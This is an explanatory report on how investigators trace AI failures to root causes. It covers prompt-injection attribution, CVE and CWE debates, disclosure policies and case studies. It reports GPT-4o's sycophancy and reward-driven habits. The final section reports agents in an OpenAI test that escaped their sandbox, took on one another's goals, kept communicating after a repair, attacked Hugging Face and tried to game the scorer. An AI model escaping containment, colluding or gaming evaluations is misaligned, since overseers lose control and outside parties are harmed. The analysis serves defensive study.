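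The difference between the source of a bad output and its root cause is easier to see when there is no attacker. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the search had retrieved a joke from Reddit. TracLLM can identify the joke as the source of the advice. But the joke was fine on Reddit, and Google would gain little by removing it. The root cause is more likely to be the search that selected the joke or the model that treated it as advice.

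The tools may even leave the root cause out of the search. Both *TracLLM* and *AttnTrace* omit the system prompt from their notation for simplicity, and search only the retrieved texts. An investigator who followed this set-up in the case of the hostile document would correctly and confidently identify the document, but would miss the loosely worded sentence in the system prompt. The vendor can avoid this by adding each sentence of the system prompt to the list of passages, but an outside reporter usually doesn't have access to it.

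Finding the trigger is still worth the effort. Microsoft could search other mailboxes for the same text to see who else had received it. An engineer could also use the email as a fixed input to test the filters, the model and the chat window, then vary its wording to see which possible repairs still work.

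## Whether the model or the application is at fault

Tracing a leak to a hostile email doesn't settle who has to repair it. To enter the leak in the public catalogues, somebody has to name a product, its affected versions and a type of weakness. The choice of product matters most because it usually determines who has to make the repair.

Three companies built the shop's assistant that reveals one customer's order to another. The shop wrote the system prompt and the order lookup, a second company trained the model, and a third supplied the framework, the ready-made code that connects the model to the rest of the application. Each company can argue that the record should name somebody else's product, whereas the engineer with the login form could have written "login page, SQL injection" without hesitation. Even when one company owns the whole product, the record can still be vague, as Microsoft's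 was for EchoLeak.

### The case for blaming the application

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the CVEs proposed for models into three groups. Some concern flaws in the software around the model, which can get CVEs in the usual way. Others concern tampered weights or poisoned data, which NVIDIA would leave to supply-chain controls. The rest concern statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or misclassifying adversarial examples, and NVIDIA doesn't regard these as vulnerabilities in the CVE sense.

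NVIDIA's main argument is an analogy with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker can't see a database's contents directly but infers them from how a web page responds to his queries. Each query amounts to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a password begins with "a". The database works as intended, and the fault lies in the application that let the attacker query it. NVIDIA holds that attacks on AI models follow the same pattern, because the model performs inference as designed while the application fails to control access or detect malicious queries.

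Before giving a model a CVE number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and fix it. It thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. For example, an attacker who copies a model by collecting its answers usually succeeds because the service allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail.

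The argument is most convincing for malicious model files. Some models are stored in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads the file. Switching to a safer format stops the attack without changing the model's answers, so the format passes the counterfactual test.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, a model in which someone planted a backdoor during training. In that case, the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and track.

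The CVE programme's rules used to be looser than NVIDIA describes. NVIDIA says a vulnerability must violate a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The 2020 rules, which Spring and colleagues quote, did not strictly define a vulnerability, and required everyone to treat an issue as one if the product's owner did. A developer could therefore have requested a CVE number for a flaw in its own model. Apple may have come close to this with CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID software that it fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple released no details, so outsiders can't tell what it changed.

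### Does an obedient model work as designed?

NVIDIA's analogy depends on what counts as the design. A database's design is written down and includes parameterised queries, so the application's developer had a warning and a remedy.

It is harder to say what a language model is designed to do. If it is designed to predict the next token, it works as designed whether it obeys a stranger's text or ignores it. NVIDIA's remark that a model under attack "applies its parameters as trained" has the same weakness, because it is true of every output of every model. Code can be flawed even when it runs exactly as written, as was the line that pasted a visitor's name into a query.

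Alternatively, the design could be the behaviour that the developer trained for and advertised. Some developers train their models to rank system prompts above tool output. On this reading, such a model fails when it follows a web page over its system prompt. Cattell and colleagues similarly define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. Intent includes the model's stated purpose and intended uses, and scope includes its known limitations.

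Whether the model or the application is at fault depends partly on the model's documentation. If a company sells a model as safe to use on untrusted web pages and the model obeys instructions in one, the model has a flaw. If the documentation warns that the model may follow instructions in any text it reads, a shop that connects it to private orders is more at fault. But a developer could then avoid all blame by listing every weakness as a known limitation, so the documentation can't be the only test.

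Who could have prevented the harm also matters. NVIDIA's analogy works well for the shop, which could have stopped its leak with a rule outside the model, but the recruiter whose model scores CVs could not have used such a rule. David C's idea of the model as a confused deputy fits both cases better, because it makes the application responsible for limiting the model and doesn't assume that the model is sound.

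The answer to NVIDIA's second question is less clear than it seems. In Penman's tests, a version of Llama trained to ignore planted instructions resisted more hijacks than the ordinary version. Susceptibility therefore varies between models, and a buyer would benefit from knowing by how much. But a CVE record normally directs users to a version without the flaw, and the trained version still had it, since 43 percent of the hijacks succeeded against it.

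The exception for backdoors also seems too narrow. A backdoored model applies its parameters as trained, just like any other, so NVIDIA's reason for the exception must be that the fault belongs to an identifiable file. A model can also acquire such a fault by accident, as in emergent misalignment, and replacing the weights file would remove it. A company deciding whether to delete that file has little reason to care whether the fault was deliberate.

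### Dividing the system into components

In a July 2026 report, Alhajjar and colleagues at the research organisation RAND divide generative AI into components, from the training data and tokeniser through the model's layers to the user interfaces, and map where vulnerabilities arise in each. They find 31 classes of vulnerability. In their view, most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws because they come from statistical learning, the make-up of the data and trade-offs in training.

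Many of these vulnerabilities can be only partly patched, according to the report. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend treating some as structural risks, which a company manages with architectural safeguards, operating limits and monitoring. They acknowledge that ordinary systems also have architectural weaknesses that persist from version to version.

A list of components would help an engineer narrow "the AI leaked an order" down to something she can test, but she couldn't always use it to determine whether the model or the application is at fault. The context window, for instance, is part of how the model works, but the application decides what goes into it. The number of classes doesn't indicate how common the flaws are, because a single class might account for most of the reports or for none.

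NVIDIA and RAND agree that a conventional patch won't remove many of the weaknesses in models. NVIDIA concludes that these weaknesses don't belong in a catalogue of discrete, fixable flaws, but Alhajjar and colleagues want clear criteria for including them in existing systems. Their disagreement is largely about what a catalogue is for. An entry without a patch is useless to a company that treats the catalogue as a list of patches to install, but it might help a company decide which model to buy.

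### Judging by the outcome

A third position defines a vulnerability by its outcome rather than its mechanism. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe this view in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*: a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works by SQL injection or prompt injection. CERT/CC's definition is consistent with this view because it doesn't depend on the mechanism.

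On this view, the shop's leak counts as a vulnerability as soon as somebody demonstrates it. That suits outside reporters, who can show that they received another customer's order details but can't inspect the weights or the system prompt. It also prevents the shop and the model's developer from each rejecting the report by blaming the other.

The outcome-based view works less well when nobody has agreed which outcomes are forbidden. A false answer or an offensive poem may not violate any security policy. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive text, but people expect AI companies to prevent some harmful uses of their products.

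The view also doesn't settle whether to fix the shop's leak by changing the order lookup, the prompt or the model. But it makes sense to decide whether the leak is a vulnerability before looking for its cause, because a company can accept a report and protect its customers before it knows why the leak happened.

### A weakness type for prompts

The CWE catalogue's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, puts the fault in the application. Under its definition, which GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces, a product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to confuse users' input with the developer's directives.

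The entry's name is similar to those for SQL injection and command injection, and Amazon's record of one such flaw lists the attack as command injection. Neutralising input means making special characters harmless, but an instruction to a language model needn't contain any. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL therefore applies here too.

If the way an application builds its prompts were the root cause, building them better would remove the failure. Results from experiments are mixed: spotlighting helped one of Penman's two models and barely affected the other, while encoding forged role markers as ordinary text made a large difference in most of Zhan and colleagues' tests. Prompt construction is therefore a cause, and sometimes a large one, but the definition leaves out the model's contribution to the failure.

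GCVE's page listed 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026. Four of them show how much the label covers.

| Product named in the record | What an attacker could do | Where an engineer might look |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | Put crafted content into an AI agent's instructions, so that commands ran in other users' names | The code that builds the conversation context |
| Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | Pass a setting through a second tool that skipped a person's consent and let Python code run | The consent check |
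| MoviePilot | Plant text on a web page that got the model to run a command and confirm it as safe | The command tool, which accepted the model's own confirmation |
| Context7 | Add instructions that coding assistants then carried out when they looked up documentation | The service that delivered the text, or the assistants that obeyed it |

The record for GitLab fits the definition best. The Amazon and MoviePilot flaws each have a cause in ordinary code, which lets the model supply a confirmation itself, so the confirmation offers little protection. An engineer could find that mistake without knowing why the model followed the hostile text. The label "prompting" might lead her to look in the wrong part of the program.

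Context7 supplies documentation to other companies' coding assistants. The vulnerability record lists Context7, which delivered the hostile text, rather than the assistants that acted on it or the models inside them. This is reasonable because blocking the text at Context7 protects every connected assistant. But the assistants would still follow the same instructions from another source, so their users would learn little from the record about their own exposure.

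### One entry for a whole method

CERT/CC's vulnerability note VU#425163 describes a flaw in classifiers trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The note names no product. An attacker who designs the input can make such a classifier give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. The note has a CERT/CC number but no CVE number, and Spring and colleagues examined whether it should have one.

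Under the 2020 CVE rules, the assignment of CVE numbers depended on whether a method could be used securely. If it could, each product that used it insecurely got its own number. For example, floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle fractions, has known errors, but programmers know how to avoid them, so each program that doesn't avoid them has its own flaw. If a method had no secure use, a single number covered the method and everything built on it. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rules, read literally, called for VU#425163 to get one CVE number covering all models trained that way.

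A CVE number for gradient descent would have been awkward to use. Severity scores run from 0 to 10 and assume a reasonable worst case. Gradient descent might be used to steer a car, where the worst case could be a crash, so Spring and colleagues scored the flaw 10. Gradient descent also has no owner, whereas a standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, published the specification for MD5. CERT/CC has no list of the products that use gradient descent. Many organisations also require their staff to fix every flaw with a CVE number promptly, but the only known remedy here was to surround the model with other protections.

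For these reasons, several of the authors and their colleagues at CERT/CC thought the note might be better as a CWE entry, which wouldn't call for a patch. They also objected that not every model receives input from attackers. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

The entry's breadth also makes it a poor statement of root cause. Banning gradient descent might prevent the failure, but it would also eliminate most modern neural networks, much as taking the login form offline kept everyone out. Ilyas and colleagues showed that the same training method produces a more robust classifier when the training data are changed. The vulnerable systems all use gradient descent, but that does not show that gradient descent is the part to change.

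Spring and colleagues then considered giving CVE numbers to individual trained models. Their example is a T-shirt whose pattern hides its wearer from two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, both available to download already trained. Numbering individual models makes the advice more specific. A building's owner could switch to infrared cameras, for example, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. But at the time, attackers could defeat any trained model if they knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open CVE.

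Naming the model would not have located the cause either. Spring and colleagues write that researchers could not say which lines of code to change or which algorithm to use instead. So a record can identify the right file, and even the right version, without anyone knowing why the failure happened.

### The evidence from 529 vulnerabilities

The difficult cases so far have involved a model's behaviour, but most of the catalogued flaws in language-model software are much more familiar. In *SoK*, the largest study of these flaws, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assigned root causes to 529 vulnerabilities reported in 75 projects between January 2023 and October 2024. Their taxonomy has four categories and 11 subcategories, with a remainder for rare types.

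| Root cause | Published total | Share | Sum of the types listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor control of a resource, such as a file or memory | 242 | 45.7% | 226 |
| Failure to neutralise input or output | 133 | 25.1% | 133 |
| Poor access control | 65 | 12.3% | 76 |
| Errors in calculation or in handling exceptions | 14 | 2.6% | 14 |
| Other | 75 | 14.2% | 80 |

The two sets of counts differ slightly, but the order of the four categories is the same in both. The most common problem, with 130 cases, is path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file path that leads out of the intended folder. In TorchServe, a program for running models, someone could upload an archive whose file names made the server write files elsewhere on the machine. An engineer can trace that flaw to the code that unpacks the archive.

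The study doesn't count ordinary coding errors separately, but its table allows an estimate. Only 28 cases, or 5 percent, have the CWE type for failing to check a generative model's output. Another 421 have types that are just as common in ordinary software. The remaining 80 have rare types that the table doesn't list, so the share with ordinary weakness types is between 80 and 95 percent. Some of these ordinary weaknesses are design mistakes rather than coding errors, and a model may have contributed to some of them.

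Even flaws that involve model output often have an ordinary software cause as well. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, asked a model to write Python code and then ran that code on the server, so a hostile prompt could make the server run an attacker's commands. The developers responded by rejecting code that contained certain patterns, including underscores in names, but the server still ran code that strangers could influence. Attackers could still get in by writing code without underscores, and this bypass got its own CVE number.

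Wang, Zhao and colleagues found available fixes for 300 of the vulnerabilities they studied and judged 24 of those fixes ineffective. The 24 ineffective fixes led to 34 further vulnerabilities. Engineers can evidently misjudge the cause of an ordinary flaw too, but they can compare the old and new code to see what they missed.

These results are good evidence against the broad claim that flaws in AI products are hard to trace. They are much weaker evidence about trained models, because the researchers chose to study the surrounding software and excluded jailbreaks and backdoors. Their "model layer" accounts for 43 percent of the cases, but it consists of software such as training frameworks and monitoring tools. None of the cases they describe was caused by a model's weights.

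Wang, Zhao and colleagues' sample favours flaws with known causes. They drew on popular GitHub projects, which leaves out closed services such as Copilot. Of the 597 reports they read closely, 397 came from huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They kept only the 529 that were relevant and detailed enough to analyse, so a failure that nobody could explain had less chance of being counted. If catalogue operators follow NVIDIA's advice and refuse most entries about models, any count of catalogue entries will show flaws mainly in applications.

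The study also uses "root cause" in a weaker sense than the counterfactual test does. The researchers grouped the vulnerabilities by CWE type, and a type such as path traversal identifies the kind of mistake but not the change that would remove it. When two of the researchers first labelled a sample independently, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed and clarified the definitions.

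### Which flaws vendors accept

In a disclosure policy, a vendor states which flaws it will consider and, sometimes, what it will pay for reports of them. Piao and colleagues collected the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no channel for reports and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often policies listed some common kinds of flaw as acceptable or excluded.

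| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they fit the outcome-based view fairly well. Vendors readily accept reports that someone has read another customer's data, but are much less willing to accept reports of only odd or unpleasant output. So a reporter who found the shop's leak would do better to describe it as unauthorised access to an order than as a jailbreak, even if a jailbreak was how it happened.

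The vendor of the coding tool Cursor is an example of the outcome-based view. Its policy doesn't mention AI flaws, yet it patched one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors take this view, since 82 percent have no specific policy on AI flaws, but that figure is weak evidence because it includes all the vendors with no reporting channel.

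Vendors' reasons for excluding flaws repeat much of the argument about causes. Seven said the reported attack resulted from expected model behaviour, which is NVIDIA's position in brief. Eight wanted clearer evidence of harm. Five mentioned failures they couldn't reproduce, which is a poor reason to reject a fault that appears in one run out of 50. OpenAI wrote that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This may be true of the repair, but a flaw with no direct fix can still leak an order.

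Some vendors have a separate address for reports about models and usually offer no reward for them. Piao and colleagues suggest, in what they call a provocative simplification, that software engineers receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists the AI bugs. If so, reporters have to guess the cause before they know where to send the report. A prompt injection that leaks data through a badly designed tool could plausibly go to either team.

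The problem is worse when the application and the model belong to different companies. Forty-eight percent of model providers have a disclosure programme that covers AI, compared with 17 percent of other AI vendors. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors forward reports to the model's provider or say publicly whose model they use.

### What FLARE-AI asks the reporter

The FLARE-AI reporting form removes some of this guesswork. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) designed it after comparing 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. FLARE-AI has between 17 and 30, depending on the reporter's answers, and only six are compulsory.

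Its definition of a flaw extends CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability to safety and other undesirable effects, so a reporter can describe what went wrong without having to explain why. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) adds that nobody has to decide whether a problem is a "vulnerability" or an "incident" before reporting it. The form's first few questions determine which others appear. The form also sorts reports by type of flaw, harm, attacker's tactic and impact.

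Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A name such as Claude covers several model families and versions, which people may use on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. These details can help to locate the cause of a failure. If the failure appears in another company's product but not when the same model receives the same text directly, the application is more likely to be at fault.

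At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the report's contents. The reporter can choose several, including developers, public databases and coordinators such as CERT/CC, and so does not have to choose between the shop and the model's developer. The version released in July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

Sending a report to everyone doesn't make anyone responsible for the repair, so a coordinator still has to compare systems. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute, quoted by Carnegie Mellon University, says a reporter who finds a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors share the same structural weakness. CERT/CC could make that comparison and issue CVE numbers where warranted. If ten products built on one model all fail on the same input but similar products built on other models don't, the fault is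 most likely in the model. CERT/CC would still have to check whether the ten products also share a framework or a prompt template.

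## What a successful repair shows about the cause

The parameterised query repaired the login form and confirmed the engineer's diagnosis, because it would not have kept the intruder out if he had got in with a stolen password. Developers of AI systems often stop a reported failure too, but many of their repairs would have worked whatever the cause was, so they do not confirm a diagnosis.

### How much a repair tells the engineer

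A working repair is evidence for a diagnosis to the extent that the repair would have failed under the rival diagnoses. Bayes' rule puts this exactly. For two diagnoses, A and B:

```
odds of A over B afterwards  =  odds before  ×  P(repair works if A) / P(repair works if B)
```

Suppose the shop's assistant has leaked an order, and the engineer thinks the cause is equally likely to be a badly worded sentence in the system prompt or fine-tuning with too few examples of refusing. The table uses invented probabilities to show what she would learn from three repairs.

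| Repair that worked | Chance of working if the sentence is the cause | Chance of working if the fine-tuning is the cause | Probability afterwards that the sentence is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the sentence | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Fine-tune on more refusals | 60% | 80% | 43% |
| Block replies that contain another customer's order number | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The filter in the bottom row is the repair most likely to work, but its success doesn't help her identify the cause. It checks only the reply, and a leaked order number looks the same whether it came from a bad prompt, weak fine-tuning, poisoned data, a hostile web page or a fault in the order lookup. If the filter catches 95 percent of leaks, it cuts a leak rate of 2 percent to 0.1 percent in all five cases.

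She may learn more from the leaks that the filter misses. If some replies spell out the order number in words, hostile text may be the cause, since someone may have planted an instruction to write it that way. A narrow repair that fails is also informative. With the numbers in the top row, if she rewrote the sentence and it didn't help, the probability that the sentence was the cause would fall from 50 to 10 percent.

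### Six kinds of repair

Developers have six main ways to repair such a failure. With each, they have to compare failure rates over many runs and check what else the repair changed.

| Repair | What success supports | What it leaves open | Side effects to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the suspect data | The data contributed to the failure | Whether a different random start or a random deletion would have done the same | Skills and knowledge that the deleted data also taught |
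| Fine-tune further | Training can suppress the failure | Whether the original cause is still in the weights | Refusals of harmless requests, lost skills, failures under unusual prompts |
| Unlearn | The model no longer shows the behaviour in tests | Whether the behaviour is gone or only hidden | Damage to related knowledge, and how quickly the behaviour returns with more training |
| Change the system prompt | The wording affects the failure | Why the model responds to that wording as it does | Other instructions the model now follows less well |
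| Filter inputs or outputs | A program can recognise the failure | The cause | Legitimate text blocked, reworded failures missed |
| Enforce a rule outside the model | The harm required the forbidden action | Why the model attempted it | Legitimate tasks blocked, other routes to the same harm |

Retraining the model without the suspect documents can give the best evidence of whether they caused the fault, provided the engineer also trains control models with the same amount of randomly chosen data removed instead. Without those controls, she can't tell whether removing the documents fixed the fault or whether any new training run would have.

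Further fine-tuning is much weaker evidence, because the new examples may be unrelated to the cause. After OpenAI misaligned a model by training it on insecure code, training it on correct health advice was enough to make it behave well again. Unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, has a similar problem. A change in one part of a model can override information stored elsewhere, as Hase and colleagues found when they edited facts. A stricter test would compare the edited model with one that never saw the data, by measuring how quickly each learns it from new examples.

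A system prompt is the easiest thing to test, because context ablation can remove it one sentence at a time. But a sentence that causes failures in one model may not cause them in another.

A rule outside the model can remove a vulnerability that nobody has fully explained. Tying the order lookup to the login session would permanently fix the shop's leak, but the engineer still wouldn't know why the assistant requested somebody else's order. Even if the shop doesn't care why, the model's developer should, because another customer may have connected the same model to a system without such a rule.

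In an emergency, developers usually restore the previous version. If that works, it shows that the fault lies somewhere in the difference between the two versions. That difference is a list of changed lines in ordinary software, but it can include every weight in a retrained model.

### GPT-4o and an update with several changes

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff were sure by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

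The symptom was gone within about five days of the start of the release, but the diagnosis took longer. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), reproduced on its community forum. Its longer account of 2 May describes several changes acting together. The update had altered how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

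One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows why a combination like this is hard to diagnose. Suppose the primary signal takes 5 points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 2. Training discourages flattery with one change (−3) or two (−1), but encourages it with all three (+1). Removing any one of the three would therefore fix the problem. Three engineers could each remove a different change, see the sycophancy disappear, and conclude that the change they removed was the root cause.

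To separate the effects of the changes, OpenAI would have had to train models with different combinations of them. Three changes give eight combinations, and ten give 1,024. OpenAI published no such comparison and called its conclusion an "early assessment". It had seen cases where the memory feature made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI also lacked a good measure of the symptom. The results of its automated tests looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy. Without such a test, OpenAI could not have checked a proposed repair before release either.

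### Goblins and a reward signal

A stranger case from 2026 came much closer to having a single cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The increase didn't seem alarming until it got worse with GPT-5.4.

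The first useful clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up the habit from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

The investigators then compared answers the model wrote to the same tasks during training, some with creature words and some without. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. AURORA similarly compares crashing and harmless runs, but it examines machine instructions rather than reward scores.

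That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not the ones elsewhere. When the investigators tracked both over training, goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit spread and developers then reinforced it by reusing the model's answers as fine-tuning examples. The investigators found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

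OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions fell. The drop did not prove that the personality's prompt was the root cause, because GPT-5.5, which never had that personality in ChatGPT, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Retiring the personality removed a setting that brought the habit out, but the training that produced the habit had already affected the next model.

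OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. Its account gives no goblin rate for a model trained after both changes, and even a low rate wouldn't show how much each change contributed. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt. The instruction would have worked equally well if the habit had come from fantasy novels. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, so the instruction is clearly a mitigation.

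The search took about five months from the first clear sign, although for much of that time nobody thought the problem was urgent. The evidence that the reward signal was the cause is good, because several separate observations agree. That evidence also depended on records that only the developer had: answers from the middle of training, the score each one received, and the fine-tuning data.

### Grok and three lines of instructions

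In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July. The next day, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which would mean the fault was in the model or its training, but by 12 July xAI had a different explanation.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the explanation that a code update on the night of 7 July had inserted outdated instructions into Grok's prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI says that its staff ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and singled out three passages: one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", one telling it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and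 one telling it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these made Grok go along with hateful threads instead of refusing.

This was context ablation applied to the instructions. But xAI's statement doesn't include failure rates, so outsiders can't tell whether each passage was enough to cause the failure on its own, whether all of them were needed, or how often Grok failed without them. Musk's diagnosis may also be partly right, since an instruction to match a user's tone does more damage in a model that is already too compliant with users.

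Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a different change, xAI's update to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, which told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. She also reported that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed. These accounts are compatible, as they were for the loosely worded sentence and the hostile document. The old instructions could have been necessary for the failure even if other instructions or the model's training had already made it more likely.

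Even if xAI's account is complete, at least two things need repair. One is the code update that let outdated instructions reach Grok, which is an ordinary software fault. The other is the model, which did not stay decent when given careless instructions. xAI removed the outdated code, reworked the whole system and published the new prompt, so even if the failure never returns, that will not show which of these measures was responsible.

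### Three bugs in ordinary code

In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints persisted, so in late August it opened an investigation that found three bugs in the software that runs the models. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes the decline to these bugs alone and says it never lowers quality to cope with demand.

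| Bug | Symptom | Evidence or repair |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 August, some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers for 0.8% of its requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Engineers corrected the routing |
| From 25 August, some servers had a wrong setting | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Engineers rolled back the change |
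| From late August, a new piece of code exposed a fault in a compiler | The program sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Engineers reproduced the fault in a short program and replaced the operation |

The third bug gives reason for caution about successful repairs in ordinary software too. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that on one type of chip the program sometimes dropped the most probable token when randomness was turned off. They added a workaround, and the symptom stopped.

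In August 2025, engineers thought they had found the root cause of a language model bug that they had been working around for months. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token were using numbers of different precision. The engineers corrected this and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. That method returned completely wrong results for some configurations. The workaround had been hiding this fault too, so its success was consistent with both diagnoses.

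The engineers confirmed the fault with a short program that reproduced it on those chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. They then switched to an exact method. Earlier, the bug had appeared and disappeared depending on which operations ran around it and even on whether debugging tools were on. Race conditions can behave the same way in software that has no trained weights.

According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, the company had identified the root causes by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared. Connecting vague complaints to particular changes was slow, but the code was not especially hard to understand once engineers knew where to look. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which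 users had seen it. The three bugs also overlapped and affected different users at different rates.

Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. The rollback may well have been the right decision, but it can't show that Sonnet 4 had the fault.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit security flaws when some of the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models ran as agents, which means they could use software tools over many steps. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in a technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and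 collaboration* (2026), with help from Redwood Research.

| Possible cause | OpenAI's findings | METR's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The agents exploited unknown flaws in supporting software and found indirect network paths | METR did not assess the safeguards, but notes that supposedly isolated agents shared a service that let them see one another's activity |
| Evaluation design | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198 | Impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and large budgets let some of them work for days |
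| Model behaviour | Training had rewarded cheating and probing, and the agents were persistent and took on one another's goals | Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their tasks |

Unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed, which is strong evidence that the evaluation contributed. An agent that could solve its task honestly had less reason to look for help. This doesn't make the tasks the root cause, though, because an agent can also respond to an impossible task by giving up.

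An earlier repair had shown that fixing one flaw was not enough. In early July, before the attack, agents overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team blocked the weakness the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages the agents had left for one another. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. The repair had fixed the reported flaw but not the behaviour that made agents look for flaws. An internal team had seen some of that behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not appreciate its significance.

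OpenAI also tried a repair at the level of the prompt. It built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get. This shows that the same weights behave very differently in different surroundings, which is useful to know for deployment. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't separate their effects or show that a missing prompt caused the behaviour.

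The two investigations describe the agents' motives somewhat differently. OpenAI's technical report emphasises agents looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents could already produce the answer to their task but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it. OpenAI's shorter account also describes this mistake. The difference matters for the repair, because hiding the answers better would help against agents that want answers but would do little about agents that already have them and are worried about how they will be scored.

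METR had good access by the standards of outside investigations. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. But there was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse much of it, and about 5 percent of the agents involved ran on that same model. They acknowledge that it made errors and that they could not rule out deliberate deception by it. They also could not run the internal research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. That was sensible containment, but it meant METR could not rerun the failure with one condition changed.

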